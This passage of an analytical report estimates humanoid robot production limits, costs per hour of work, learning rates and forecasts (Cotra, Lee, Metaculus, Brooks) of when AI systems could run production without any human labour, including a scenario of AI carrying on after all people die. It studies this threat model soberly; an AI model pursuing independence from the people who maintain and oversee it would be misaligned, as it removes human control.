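The comparison could be wrong in either direction. Robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more than fighter planes, so companies might invest more heavily than any country did in wartime. But governments at war can order car factories to make tanks. Even with wartime urgency and a great deal of public money, the synthetic-rubber industry took four years to grow from almost nothing. Ukraine's drone makers started in small workshops and helped raise output above 2 million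 a year, but a humanoid is much harder to assemble in a workshop.

### Factories and reducers

Past growth rates don't show what would run out first, so Denain and Rivière also look at factories and parts. A new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months to build and could take six to nine with unlimited money, an estimate based partly on Tesla's Shanghai plant. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, but converting a car plant can take six to ten months. Tesla's experience in Fremont fits that estimate. The last cars left the line in early May 2026, and the company announced the first production robots five and a half months later, though it was still far from full output.

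The 20 very large plants in the 10-million scenario would cover about 110 million square feet in total, assuming a robot factory makes about as many robots per square foot as a car factory makes cars.

Most humanoid parts are plentiful. The world makes 7 billion cameras and tens of billions of bearings a year, so even a million humanoids would hardly affect supply. The scarcest part is the reducer, the precision gear between a motor and a joint that trades speed for force. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers. The low-to-medium-priced design in the calculation uses six planetary reducers, for heavily loaded joints such as the hips, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. World output is about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, each enough for 500,000 humanoids of this design.

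The next limits are higher. The world's supply of strain wave gears, which fit into wrists and fingers, would be enough for a million humanoids a year, that of torque sensors and precise position sensors for 1.25 million, and that of servo motors for about 4.5 million. These limits assume that humanoids get the entire supply, so the practical limits are lower.

At the third-quarter rate, humanoids would use about an eighth of the reducer ceiling. If output kept doubling every six months, it would reach the ceiling in early 2028. Tesla's target of a million robots a year is by itself twice the ceiling, and its robot needs more small gears than the design used in the calculation. Denain and Rivière estimate that the current Optimus has about 50 actuators per hand, and that such hands could raise the number of reducers per robot threefold or more. Repair work may need hands like these, though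 they think the near-term jobs in warehouses and light manufacturing do not.

Reducers are much easier to make than chips because their tolerances are in micrometres instead of nanometres and they don't need clean rooms. Existing expansion plans suggest that output could at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. Denain and Rivière think this would support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. After a surge in demand, a 10- to 30-fold increase in output would support 5 to 15 million a year.

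World totals also don't show who can get the parts. Chinese export limits on magnets can delay an American robot maker even when the world produces enough magnets. New US rules generally stop foreign-made advanced robots from getting the approval they need for sale, according to TechRepublic. Robots could therefore become common in China several years before they do in the United States. The US makers Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred robots or fewer in 2025, according to Omdia data reported by Fortune (2026).

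### How many by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière account for limits on factories and parts when they estimate how many robots industry could be making per year by the end of 2030, three years after a surge in demand.

| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Only if things go very well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
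| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid figures are lower than you would expect from the wartime comparison because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving about two years of production at full speed. Drone production could increase sooner because it doesn't need such specialised factories.

Even if annual output were high by the end of 2030, the fleet would not yet be large. If humanoid output grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 a year to 10 million a year over those three years, makers would have built about 7.5 million robots. If output then stayed at 10 million a year and each robot lasted five years, the fleet would eventually reach 50 million. Cotra guessed that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, so production on this scale could supply enough robots to replace them within the 2030s, if the robots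 could do the work.

Denain and Rivière's whole scenario assumes that the leap in ability happens by the end of 2027. They don't estimate how likely that is or model what a far more capable AI system might change.

Above all, they mostly leave out robots that help build robots, the process behind Forethought's and Binder's doubling times of about a year. They expect this process to shorten their timelines, but only after the first few waves of production, because it requires many capable robots to be at work already. Replacing people on the assembly line would probably help least, since few of those jobs need advanced skills. Robots would save more time if they could install and adjust the precision machines in new reducer factories.

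## What a robot costs and what its work costs

Makers will build millions of humanoids only if each one does enough work to justify its price. Prices have fallen fast because makers have brought out smaller robots, accepted lower profits and found cheaper ways to produce the same machine. Only cheaper production can keep prices falling for long without making the robots less capable.

Most of the prices below are Chinese prices from ECNS's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026), converted at the article's exchange rate. The price of Unitree's G1 comes from Binder.

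| Robot | Price | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| Noetix Bumi | $1,500 | Launch price |
| Unitree R1 | $4,000 | Starting price |
| Booster K1 | $4,400 | Starting price |
| Astribot T1 | $13,300 | Starting price |
| Unitree G1 | $13,500 | Approximate selling price |
| Leju Kuavo | $45,400 | Average for 2025 |

The Kuavo, which loads bearing parts at ZhaoFeng, costs about 30 times as much as the Bumi, a consumer product. A headline about a $1,500 humanoid is therefore a poor guide to the price of factory work.

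### Why Unitree's prices fell

Unitree's average selling price fell by 72 per cent in about two years, according to the stock-market prospectus that ECNS cites. The average cost of making its humanoids fell much less.

| Unitree's humanoids | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number sold | 5 | 410 | 3,551 |
| Average price (yuan) | 593,000 | 260,000 | 167,000 |
| Average production cost (yuan) | 73,200 | 82,300 | 62,200 |

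All five humanoids Unitree sold in 2023 were full-size H1s. Unitree launched the child-sized G1 in 2024, and it soon outsold the H1. *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026), an analysis for the research newsletter SemiAnalysis, puts the H1's launch price at roughly $90,000 and the early G1's at $30,000 to $50,000. The change of model therefore explains much of the fall in the average price, though Unitree also cut its prices in 2025. Cheaper production explains little, because the average production cost dropped by only 11,000 yuan while the average price dropped by 426,000. Unitree charged eight times the production cost in 2023, when hardly anyone else sold humanoids. In 2025 it charged less than three times the cost, partly because the G1 has a lower profit margin than the H1.

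Unitree could still cut its prices considerably without lowering its production costs. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026) gives a gross margin of about 60 per cent for Unitree's core businesses in 2025. The company's humanoid revenue that year was 868 million yuan, or roughly 158,000 yuan for each of the 5,500 robots it shipped.

The price of the G1 alone is better evidence because it doesn't involve a change of model. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that it fell from over $50,000 to $27,300 in 12 to 18 months, and they estimate that the robot's parts cost $8,976. The $27,300 price is about twice Binder's figure, presumably because it is for a better-equipped version.

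Early G1s could carry 2 to 3 kilograms with bent arms for two or three minutes before the motors overheated and needed at least half an hour to cool. Current ones carry 5 kilograms for 10 to 15 minutes. The cost of an hour of carrying has therefore fallen faster than the price of the robot.

Some discounts don't reflect lower production costs. In November 2026 the American seller FF EAI Robotics Ecosystem (2026) cut the price of one humanoid from $64,990 to $44,990 for Black Friday. A chart of prices over time would show a 31 per cent drop, even though the robot was no cheaper to make.

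### Parts with and without Chinese suppliers

McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* estimates the parts for a typical humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000 and gives the usual long-term target as less than $20,000. Actuators account for 40 to 60 per cent of the cost, sensors for 10 to 20 per cent and computing for 10 to 15 per cent. The G1 already costs well below that target, but it is small and can hold 5 kilograms at arm's length for only about a minute.

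A good pair of robot hands can cost as much as all the parts of a Unitree G1. Counterpoint Research estimates that Tesla's Optimus V3 cost more than $60,000 to make in the second half of 2026, and that its hands account for nearly 20 per cent of the parts cost. If parts make up most of the manufacturing cost, the hands cost roughly $10,000. Tesla reportedly aims to cut the cost of the whole robot to $20,000.

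Robot parts are much cheaper from Chinese suppliers, though estimates of the difference vary. *Humanoid Buy #2*, from the investment newsletter Trader Joe (2026), cites a Morgan Stanley estimate for 2025 that a humanoid's parts cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and nearly $130,000 without them. Knuhtsen and colleagues give a smaller difference, saying that parts in general can be 20 to 40 per cent cheaper in China. At that discount, parts that cost $46,000 in China would cost $58,000 to $77,000 from Western suppliers.

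The largest savings are on motors and gears. Unitree's own motors can cost as little as 30 to 40 per cent of the Western price, and strain wave gears from the Chinese maker Leaderdrive sometimes cost a third as much as those from its Japanese rival Harmonic Drive. If half of the $46,000 goes on actuators at a third of the Western price, and everything else is 30 per cent cheaper than in the West, the equivalent Western parts would cost about $102,000, which is still below Morgan Stanley's figure.

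Cheaper parts don't always make a robot's work cheaper. A gear that sold for a third of the price but lasted a quarter as long would cost more per hour of use. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* notes that Chinese suppliers are still trying to close a gap in precision, and Knuhtsen and colleagues still regard Harmonic Drive as the leader in reliability.

American companies may also lose access to these savings. Sun reported in the South China Morning Post that analysts warned Tesla might not reach $20,000 without Chinese suppliers. China has since responded to American limits on foreign-made robots with export curbs, according to DealStreetAsia's *Humanoid robot maker Unitree targets $9b valuation in Shanghai IPO*. Unitree's existing models have American approval, but the American limits could keep future ones off the US market.

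### How costs fall with experience

Manufacturers usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles. If cost halves after *k* doublings, the cost after *n* doublings is

*C* = *C*₀ × 2^(−*n*/*k*)

where *C*₀ is the starting cost. One doubling therefore cuts the cost by 1 − 2^(−1/*k*), which is 50 per cent when *k* is 1 and about 21 per cent when *k* is 3.

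Forethought collected values of *k* for several sectors. The learning rates follow from the formula.

| Sector | Doublings to halve cost (*k*) | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 1 | 50% |
| Hardware industries | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Energy industries | 2–10 | 7–29% |

The figure for robots comes from the fund manager ARK Invest, which doesn't provide the raw data. Forethought says it has no trustworthy data for robots, but it expects the number of robots to double one to five times before they become twice as easy to make. This corresponds to learning rates of 13 to 50 per cent.

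Unitree's production figures allow a rough check. Its four-legged robots cost an average of 22,300 yuan to make in 2022 and 12,100 yuan in the first nine months of 2025. Over that time, the number Unitree had built since the start of 2022 rose from about 2,500 to 34,000, or 3.8 doublings. That gives a learning rate of about 15 per cent. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because including robots built before 2022 would reduce the number of doublings.

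For humanoids, the average cost fell by 24 per cent between 2024 and the first nine months of 2025, while cumulative production rose from about 550 to 4,260. This is a learning rate of 9 per cent. The cost of any given model may have fallen by less, since the smaller G1 probably made up a growing share of sales. These figures cover one company over less than two years, so they can't settle the question, but 9 per cent is far below ARK's 50 per cent.

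A low rate would make sense if many of the parts are already mature products. Guo Tao, a researcher at a Chinese consultancy, told ECNS that electric-car suppliers can provide more than half of a humanoid's core components. Doubling the number of humanoids hardly changes how many motors and batteries those suppliers make, so they gain little new experience. Force sensors have more room to improve. McKinsey notes that they benefit little from car production and that each needs careful calibration, with little automation so far.

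Cost forecasts depend heavily on the assumed learning rate. It determines how much cumulative production must grow for the cost of a robot to fall by two-thirds, from $60,000 to $20,000.

| Learning rate | Growth in cumulative production | Time if it doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3-fold | 10 months |
| 21% | 27-fold | 2.4 years |
| 15% | About 110-fold | 3.4 years |
| 9% | About 3,000-fold | 5.8 years |

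A single company can go through its early doublings of output quickly. If Tesla's first 1,000 robots cost $60,000 each and its learning rate were 21 per cent, the cost per robot would fall to $20,000 after 27,000 robots. At its target of 20,000 a week, Tesla would build that many in under ten days. Costs rarely fall that fast, though, because engineers need time to find improvements and suppliers need time to install new machines.

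### Binder's six weeks, recalculated

A buyer cares less about the price of the robot than about the cost of its work. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks if it works around the clock. The example assumes that the robot works at human speed without stopping and costs nothing to repair or supervise.

More cautious values change the result considerably.

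- Speed: 40 per cent of a person's, roughly as at ZhaoFeng.
- Hours: 84 a week, half of Binder's figure. This is an assumption.
- Service life: two years, with no resale value. Knuhtsen and colleagues assume this for the G1.
- Repairs: a service contract at 15 per cent of the robot's price each year, also their assumption. They say 5 to 10 per cent is typical in industry.
- Supervision: one person at $30 an hour for every ten robots. This is an assumption too, since the companies using humanoids have published almost nothing about it.

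The next table adds these one at a time.

| Included in the calculation | Time to pay back $30,000 |
|---|---|
| Binder's example | 6 weeks |
| 40% of human speed | 15 weeks |
| Half the hours | 30 weeks |
| Repairs | 33 weeks |
| A tenth of a supervisor | 45 weeks |

The robot still pays for itself within its two-year life. For each hour it works, purchase costs $3.42, repairs $1.03 and supervision $3.00, or $7.45 in total. Because the robot takes two and a half hours to do what a person does in one, using it to do an hour's worth of human work costs $18.63, 38 per cent less than the worker's $30. The calculation leaves out electricity, which would add only a few cents, and the cost of preparing the robot for the job, which takes weeks or months at present.

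### Which assumption matters most

The table below shows how the cost of one hour's worth of human work changes from $18.63 when a single input becomes twice as bad or twice as good.

| Input | Starting value | Twice as bad | Twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 40% of a person's | $37.26 | $9.32 |
| Hours worked | 84 a week | $29.76 | $13.06 |
| Purchase price | $30,000 | $29.76 | $13.06 |
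| Service life | 2 years | $27.19 | $14.35 |
| Robots per supervisor | 10 | $26.13 | $14.88 |
| Yearly repairs | 15% of price | $21.20 | $17.35 |

Speed matters most because a slow robot uses more of everything else for each job. Longer hours probably have a smaller effect than the table shows, because its figures are based on a two-year robot life regardless of how hard the robot works, whereas gears and cables wear out mainly through use.

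Supervision, however, has the widest plausible range. With one person for every 30 robots, the cost is about $14 per hour of human work. If each robot needs its own operator at $30 an hour, the cost rises to $86, nearly three times that of employing a person to do the work. Even if the robots and their repairs were free, one supervisor for every ten robots would cost $7.50 per hour of human work, so below a certain price, making robots cheaper hardly helps unless they also need less supervision.

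If the robot's purchase price is about $60,000, roughly what Optimus costs to make, it only just breaks even against the American worker. It compares even less well where wages are low. If workers and supervisors cost $8 an hour, again an assumption, the $30,000 robot does an hour's worth of human work for about $13, and a Kuavo at its average price would do it for about $19. A factory with such wages would need a reason other than immediate savings to use the robots, such as training data or a government subsidy.

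More optimistic estimates are mostly based on faster robots. In one from Morgan Stanley, which Investing.com reported under the unrelated headline *Fubotv earnings beat by $0.10, revenue topped estimates*, a robot costs $5 an hour and does the work of two people who each earn $25 an hour. Its hourly cost is not far from the $7.45 calculated here, but it works five times as fast as the robot in that calculation, so an hour's worth of human work costs $2.50.

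Knuhtsen and colleagues calculate that a G1 moving totes between small mobile robots and conveyors can cost less than $30 an hour. They chose a job in which speed hardly matters, since a person doing it spends much of the time waiting for the other machines. The totes weigh only 2 to 4 kilograms. The calculation allows for the 5 to 10 minutes the G1 needs to cool down after every 10 to 15 minutes of work.

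Their calculation also assumes that a person always steers the robot. On their figures for price, service life and repairs, the robot itself costs about $3 an hour if it is on duty for two eight-hour shifts every day, which leaves most of the $30 for the operator. The buyer saves money if the operator earns less than the worker the robot replaces, or can steer a second robot while the first cools down. Either way, the job takes as much human labour as before.

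### Cheap work that still depends on people

Suppose companies bought 100 million robots like the one in the recalculated example and spent half of the repair money on technicians at $30 an hour. This is the labour involved, counting 2,000 hours as a year of full-time work.

| | Hours a year per robot | Full-time workers for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Human work the robots replace | 1,752 | 88 million |
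| Supervision | 438 | 22 million |
| Technicians' repair work | 75 | 4 million |

The fleet would do the work of 88 million people and save its owners a great deal of money, but it would stop running without the other 26 million people. That 26 million is in the range of Cotra's guess of how many people today's AI systems depend on, and it leaves out everyone who makes the robots' spare parts.

Competition on cost would probably reduce supervision first, since it accounts for 40 per cent of the cost of the work, while repairs account for only 14 per cent. An owner would save as much from a robot that worked 16 per cent faster as from one that never needed repair, so makers have more reason to improve speed than to replace technicians. The incentive to replace technicians is stronger where a broken robot stops a whole production line, because the lost output can cost far more than the repair.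 But a company can also protect against lost output by keeping a spare robot and letting a technician fix the broken one later.

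## When forecasters expect production without people

A fleet that would stop without 26 million supervisors and technicians is far from running on its own. In a conversation for the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee forecast when AI will become self-sufficient, in Cotra's sense of the term, and their dates are decades apart.

Cotra thinks production without people is more likely than not within ten years, and that it could well come sooner. In Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that it might happen within five. To illustrate the ten-year forecast, she imagined a plague that kills everyone in early 2036, and thought the AI systems could probably carry on for centuries afterwards.

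Lee finds it hard to give numbers, but he puts the chance within 20 years below 10 per cent. His median is 50 years, or about 2076, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

### Why the dates are so far apart

Lee and Cotra disagree more about robots than about AI. Cotra recalled Lee writing on Twitter that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. But he doubts that it would have enough suitable robot bodies. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough, which she believes was also the main problem with self-driving cars. If she is right, better software would make existing designs useful, and factories already produce those by the thousand.

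Laboratory evidence supports Cotra's view that control, more than hardware, limits robots now. Human operators can steer a humanoid robot through tasks that no AI model completes. In a review of robot abilities, Epoch AI identifies getting robots to work in new settings as the main bottleneck, and reports that most demonstrations show robots that engineers have tuned for one task in one place. Hardware could become the limit once control improves.

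Lee thinks today's robots have hands that struggle to apply the right amount of force and bodies that wear out too soon. He describes a prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for 10 to 30 years.

At least one robot has done far better than Lee's prototype. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) mentions a Sawyer, an upper-body robot made by his former company Rethink Robotics. A factory in Oregon shut it down in late 2025 after 35,236 hours of operation, equivalent to four years of running nonstop or nearly 18 years at 2,000 hours a year. Sawyer had no legs to wear out, and people were there to maintain it, but it shows that a factory robot can last much longer than the two years buyers might assume for a cheap humanoid.

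Lee also suspects that some human abilities depend on biology. Nobody knows how to build a machine that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird, although aeroplanes outperform birds in several ways. Human fingers also heal when cut, unlike steel ones. If robots need an equivalent of such abilities, Lee thinks it could take decades to invent, though he expects that sufficiently clever AI would probably find a way.

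They also disagree about how far profit will drive automation. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold up the AI industry for more than a couple of years once machines can do the work. The industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology, and if a supplier were slow to automate, an AI company could take over that stage of production itself. This is plausible for data centres and chip factories, but less so for power grids and mines, which a self-sufficient system would also need and which have their own regulators.

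Lee expects people to keep a small part of most jobs, but he would change his mind if companies could put humanoids into a growing share of jobs. He could then imagine that share reaching 100 per cent after a decade or so. His date is therefore late mostly because he doubts that this process will start soon.

Cotra's forecast also covers the route through tiny self-copying machines, which raises her total. If she gave robots a 40 per cent chance by 2036 and engineered biology an independent 20 per cent chance, for example, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 52 per cent. Slow progress in robotics would then lower her forecast but would not refute it.

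### What other forecasters are predicting

Most published forecasts are about much smaller events than self-sufficiency. Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of volunteers, launched a series of robotics questions with Epoch AI in April 2026, alongside the study by Denain and Rivière. A user called exmateriae wrote many of the site's robotics questions, including ones about when robots will build furniture, a computer and a small house.

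The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive. It defines this milestone as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This could happen without any improvement in robots.

Brooks made a set of dated predictions in 2018, many in the form "no earlier than", and has reviewed them every year since. In 2025 he added a prediction that the dexterity of humanoid robots in real use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though he expects it to improve markedly from today's level. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he also keeps his original dates for home robots and dexterous hands.

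The next table compares these forecasts with those of Cotra and Lee. The Metaculus estimates are from October 2026, except those for the household robot and the nappy-changing robot, which Metaculus (2024) listed in October 2025.

| Event | Forecast | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI | Mid-2028 | AI Futures Project |
| Robots on sale can build IKEA furniture on their own | November 2029 | Metaculus |
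| Robots on sale can build a personal computer on their own | February 2030 | Metaculus |
| General-purpose robots can build a small house on their own | August 2032 | Metaculus |
| A reliable general household robot exists | August 2032 | Metaculus |
| A robot can change nappies | July 2041 | Metaculus |
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2030 at the earliest, and he hopes by 2040 | Brooks |
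| An affordable robot can get around almost any American home | 2035 at the earliest | Brooks |
| AI systems and their machines need no human labour anywhere | More likely than not by 2036 | Cotra |
| The same | About 2076 | Lee |

Of the smaller events, building a small house is the closest to what this report means by construction. But even a robot that built one alone would use cement, pipes and window glass from factories run by people, and a person would have to repair the robot. Self-sufficiency could still be decades away even if a robot builds the house in 2032, as forecast.

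The order of the dates is also odd, because Metaculus forecasters expect a robot to build a house nine years before one changes a nappy. They may think that handling a baby demands much higher safety standards than handling bricks. The two estimates also come from different people and were made a year apart, and only 16 people forecast the date for the house. Most of the robotics questions on exmateriae's list have between 11 and 32 forecasters, so a few new forecasters can shift a date by months.

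That may be part of why the computer-building date moved. In June 2026, the estimate for Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was August 2030, with 19 forecasters. By October, four more had joined and the estimate was six months earlier.

Some questions are about money and sales. Forecasters give a 60 per cent chance that an organisation or state will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. In October 2025, Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) estimated that 3.47 million humanoids would be sold for household tasks before 2031. Starting from 16,000 humanoids in 2025, yearly output would have to double every eight or nine months to reach that total, even if every humanoid went to a home. Sales on that scale would also be weak evidence about whether robots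 can run a power station.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and people with strong forecasting records, and one recent round covered robotics. The results in its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) are about AI's overall effect on American life, which the panel now expects to be greater than it expected nine months earlier. A large effect on society is compatible with any date for self-sufficiency, because AI could transform office work and still leave nearly all repairs to people.

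### How long it would take to build 100 million robots

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with all the necessary human abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable robots. A simple sum shows what growth this requires. If makers produced 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and output then grows by a factor *r* each year, the total built by the end of the *n*th year after 2025 is

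16,000 × (*r*^(*n*+1) − 1)/(*r* − 1)

The factor *r* is 4 if yearly output doubles every six months, 2 if it doubles every 12 months and about 1.41 if it doubles every 24 months. With 12-month doubling, the total is 66 million at the end of 2036 and 131 million a year later.

| Yearly output doubles every | Output in 2026 | Output in 2030 | 100 million built in | A billion built in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
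| 6 months | 64,000 | 16 million | 2032 | 2033 |
| 12 months | 32,000 | 512,000 | 2037 | 2040 |
| 24 months | 23,000 | 91,000 | 2047 | 2054 |

Output in 2026 looks likely to fall between the first two rows, and analysts' forecasts for 2030 are close to the second row. For there to be 100 million robots by the start of 2036, when Cotra's ten-year period ends, makers would have to double output about every ten months. Her forecast might require fewer robots, since she speaks of "millions of bodies". If output doubled every 12 months, the total would reach ten million during 2034.

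The sum ignores retirements, which make little difference while output is growing. Even in the slowest row, a five-year service life would delay a working fleet of 100 million by only a year, from 2047 to 2048, because most of the robots would have been built recently.

Lee's scale-up has a doubling time close to those in the first two rows. Going from 1,000 robots to 100 million takes nearly 17 doublings, so doing it in 10 to 20 years means doubling every 7 to 14 months. If the scale-up ended at his median date of 2076, it would have begun between 2056 and 2066. Most of his 50 years must therefore be for inventing a good enough robot and dealing with the last jobs that only people can do, rather than for manufacturing.

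Cotra asked him whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and output was doubling each year. He accepted that costs and production become fairly predictable at that stage, but said repairability would still be a separate problem. By his standard, production of good enough robots hasn't started, because none of the 16,000 robots made in 2025 had the abilities he requires.

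The dates in the table therefore show only when there might be enough robots. A hundred million small humanoids would satisfy the calculation even if none of them could replace a bearing. The necessary ability might arrive before or after the robots do. If ability came first, the shortage of robots would limit progress, as in Denain and Rivière's scenario. If the robots came first, new software could make a large existing fleet more useful, provided its hands and motors were good enough.

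None of these doublings is guaranteed to last, either. The six-month row requires 16 million humanoids in 2030 and 66 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière think the 2030 figure is possible only if there is a leap in ability and things go very well afterward. Demand from research and shows may run out before robots become useful. Denain and Rivière note that arms production in the Second World War grew enormously for several years, then fell sharply as soon as the need disappeared.

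Brooks offers SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket as a comparison. Its total launches rose from 46 after eight years to 582 after 16, which he calculates as growth of 38 per cent a year. He calls that very high for a complex technology and admits he didn't foresee it. At that rate, the total doubles about every 26 months, slightly slower than in the table's last row. Robots are much smaller than rockets and easier to mass-produce, so their numbers could well grow faster, but few complex products have doubled every year for 12 years. Growth could also speed up if robots learned to do most of the work of making robots.

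### Driverless cars and delivery robots

Lee's caution comes largely from watching simpler robots spread slowly. Six years before the conversation, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that brought people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure why. He thinks the hardware needed no breakthrough, so he suspects a mixture of repairs, the human labour needed to look after the robots, and thin profit margins.

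Brooks counts at least three people in every robot food delivery: someone who loads the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who stands by to take over if there is a problem. He predicted that a robot would be able to carry a parcel the last ten yards from a van to the inside of a house in 2028 at the earliest. In mid-2026 he wrote that he still hadn't seen a plausible demonstration.

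Driverless cars have a longer record. Brooks's 2017 list has 20 predictions about them by senior executives. Eighteen had target dates up to the end of 2025, and by his count none of those had come true. Lee adds that ten years ago Waymo's software already handled about 99 per cent of situations correctly, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent. That improvement means cutting the failure rate to a hundredth of what it was.

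Brooks has also made the opposite mistake of expecting progress to be too slow. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. At the start of 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like one, eight years before his date. He doesn't count it as fully driverless because people still help the cars.

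That objection is decisive for self-sufficiency, though it hardly matters to most passengers. Waymo's remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, for example, and the company pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests for a human check that a backlog built up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. The cars needed the most help when other infrastructure had failed, which is also when an AI system without people would most need its machines to work unaided.

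Waymo has continued to expand, and by August 2026 it had permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. Brooks describes the decades of development behind this in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. In 1987 he first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway, and in 2012 he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars. He argues that software usually takes 20 years or more to spread, that hardware takes longer, and that technologies that reshaped the world economy did so only after more than 50 years of large-scale use.

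When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different. His examples are a good reason to distrust short timelines, but in all of them people did the labour and the engineering. If AI takes over much of the engineering, and robots later take over much of the labour, the lengths of past cycles will be a weaker guide. Self-driving cars are also a hard case in one respect, because they share roads with the public and a mistake can kill somebody. A robot in a fenced-off factory could make many more mistakes before anyone stopped it.

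### Forecasts that came too late

In software, many recent forecasts have been too cautious. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) summarises METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. That length rose more than a thousandfold, from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. In the spring of 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its central forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after publishing the model behind it, partly because of a new version of METR's measurements and results from newer AI models.

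Forecasters have also underestimated the money going into robots. State of AI, a yearly review of the industry, predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off, but it rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. The review now counts that forecast as wrong. It still questions whether the robots are useful enough, and treats further orders after customers' pilots as the evidence to watch for.

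Opinion about robots has also shifted. In October 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a 45 per cent chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. By July 2026 the forecast had risen to 74 per cent. Part of the reason is that many robots already cost less than $20,000, so the remaining doubt is mostly about whether they will be able to learn new tasks from video.

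Hardly any of these errors involve physical work. METR's tasks and the automated coder are about software, the investment figures are about money, and the Metaculus changes are revised opinions about events that haven't happened yet. The errors show that forecasters can badly underestimate how quickly AI will advance, but they are weaker evidence that forecasters make the same mistake about physical machinery such as pumps and bearings.

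### How much weight the dates deserve

Expert judgement deserves only modest weight here, because nobody has a record of forecasting this event or anything much like it. Cotra works on AI risk and Lee writes about driverless vehicles, and each relies heavily on the history they know best. Brooks has built robots for decades, including thousands sold to factories, but his company supplies mobile robots to warehouses and factories, which humanoid makers also want as customers. His "no earlier than" predictions are also easier to get right than a date, since they count as correct even if the event never happens.

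The records of AI and driverless vehicles are relevant to different parts of the problem. If general AI models keep getting better at controlling robots, as the GPT-6 trials suggest they might, robot control could arrive sooner than forecast, as happened with software. Durable hands, new mines and a repair service for 100 million machines have more in common with Waymo and Starship. Self-sufficiency requires all of these at once, so its date depends on the slowest part. 2036 looks early to me as a central estimate for the robot route, because control, durability, manufacturing and the whole supply chain would all have to be ready within a decade.

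Lee's median also has a weakness. He accepts that AI may have the necessary mental abilities within about ten years. If so, it could spend the next 40 years helping to design better hands, gears and factories. Physical tests and construction would still take time, but it is hard to see why they would take that long unless the human body really relies on something engineers can't imitate.

Weighting Cotra's and Lee's forecasts equally gives a little over a one in four chance of self-sufficient AI by 2036, because Lee gives the first decade almost no chance. This average rests on only two opinions, and evidence on a single point, such as how long a humanoid robot in heavy use lasts between repairs, could reasonably change it a lot.

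## Which measurements would show the gap narrowing

Collier asked Cotra and Lee what they would expect to see within two or three years if Cotra's ten-year forecast were on track. Cotra wanted to graph how good robot hands are and how fast factories make humanoids. If hands stayed poor, she would ask whether $100 million could produce a great one, to find out whether engineers lack the knowledge or companies lack the profit motive. She would also watch general-purpose robot control, and said total stagnation there would push back her date for the robot route.

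Lee would watch how many robots there are, what they can do, and especially what they cost and how easily people can repair them. A rapid rise in the number of humanoids would make him think he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still essential to the work. Cotra cares less about the type of machine. She would map every stage of AI production, including TSMC's chip factories and the power supply, and see whether robots of any kind took over more of the tasks.

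Better robot hands and more robots would be evidence for Cotra's view, but people could still be doing all the repairs after both arrive. Cotra's map would show whether they were, though nobody has made one yet.

### Published scales of robot autonomy

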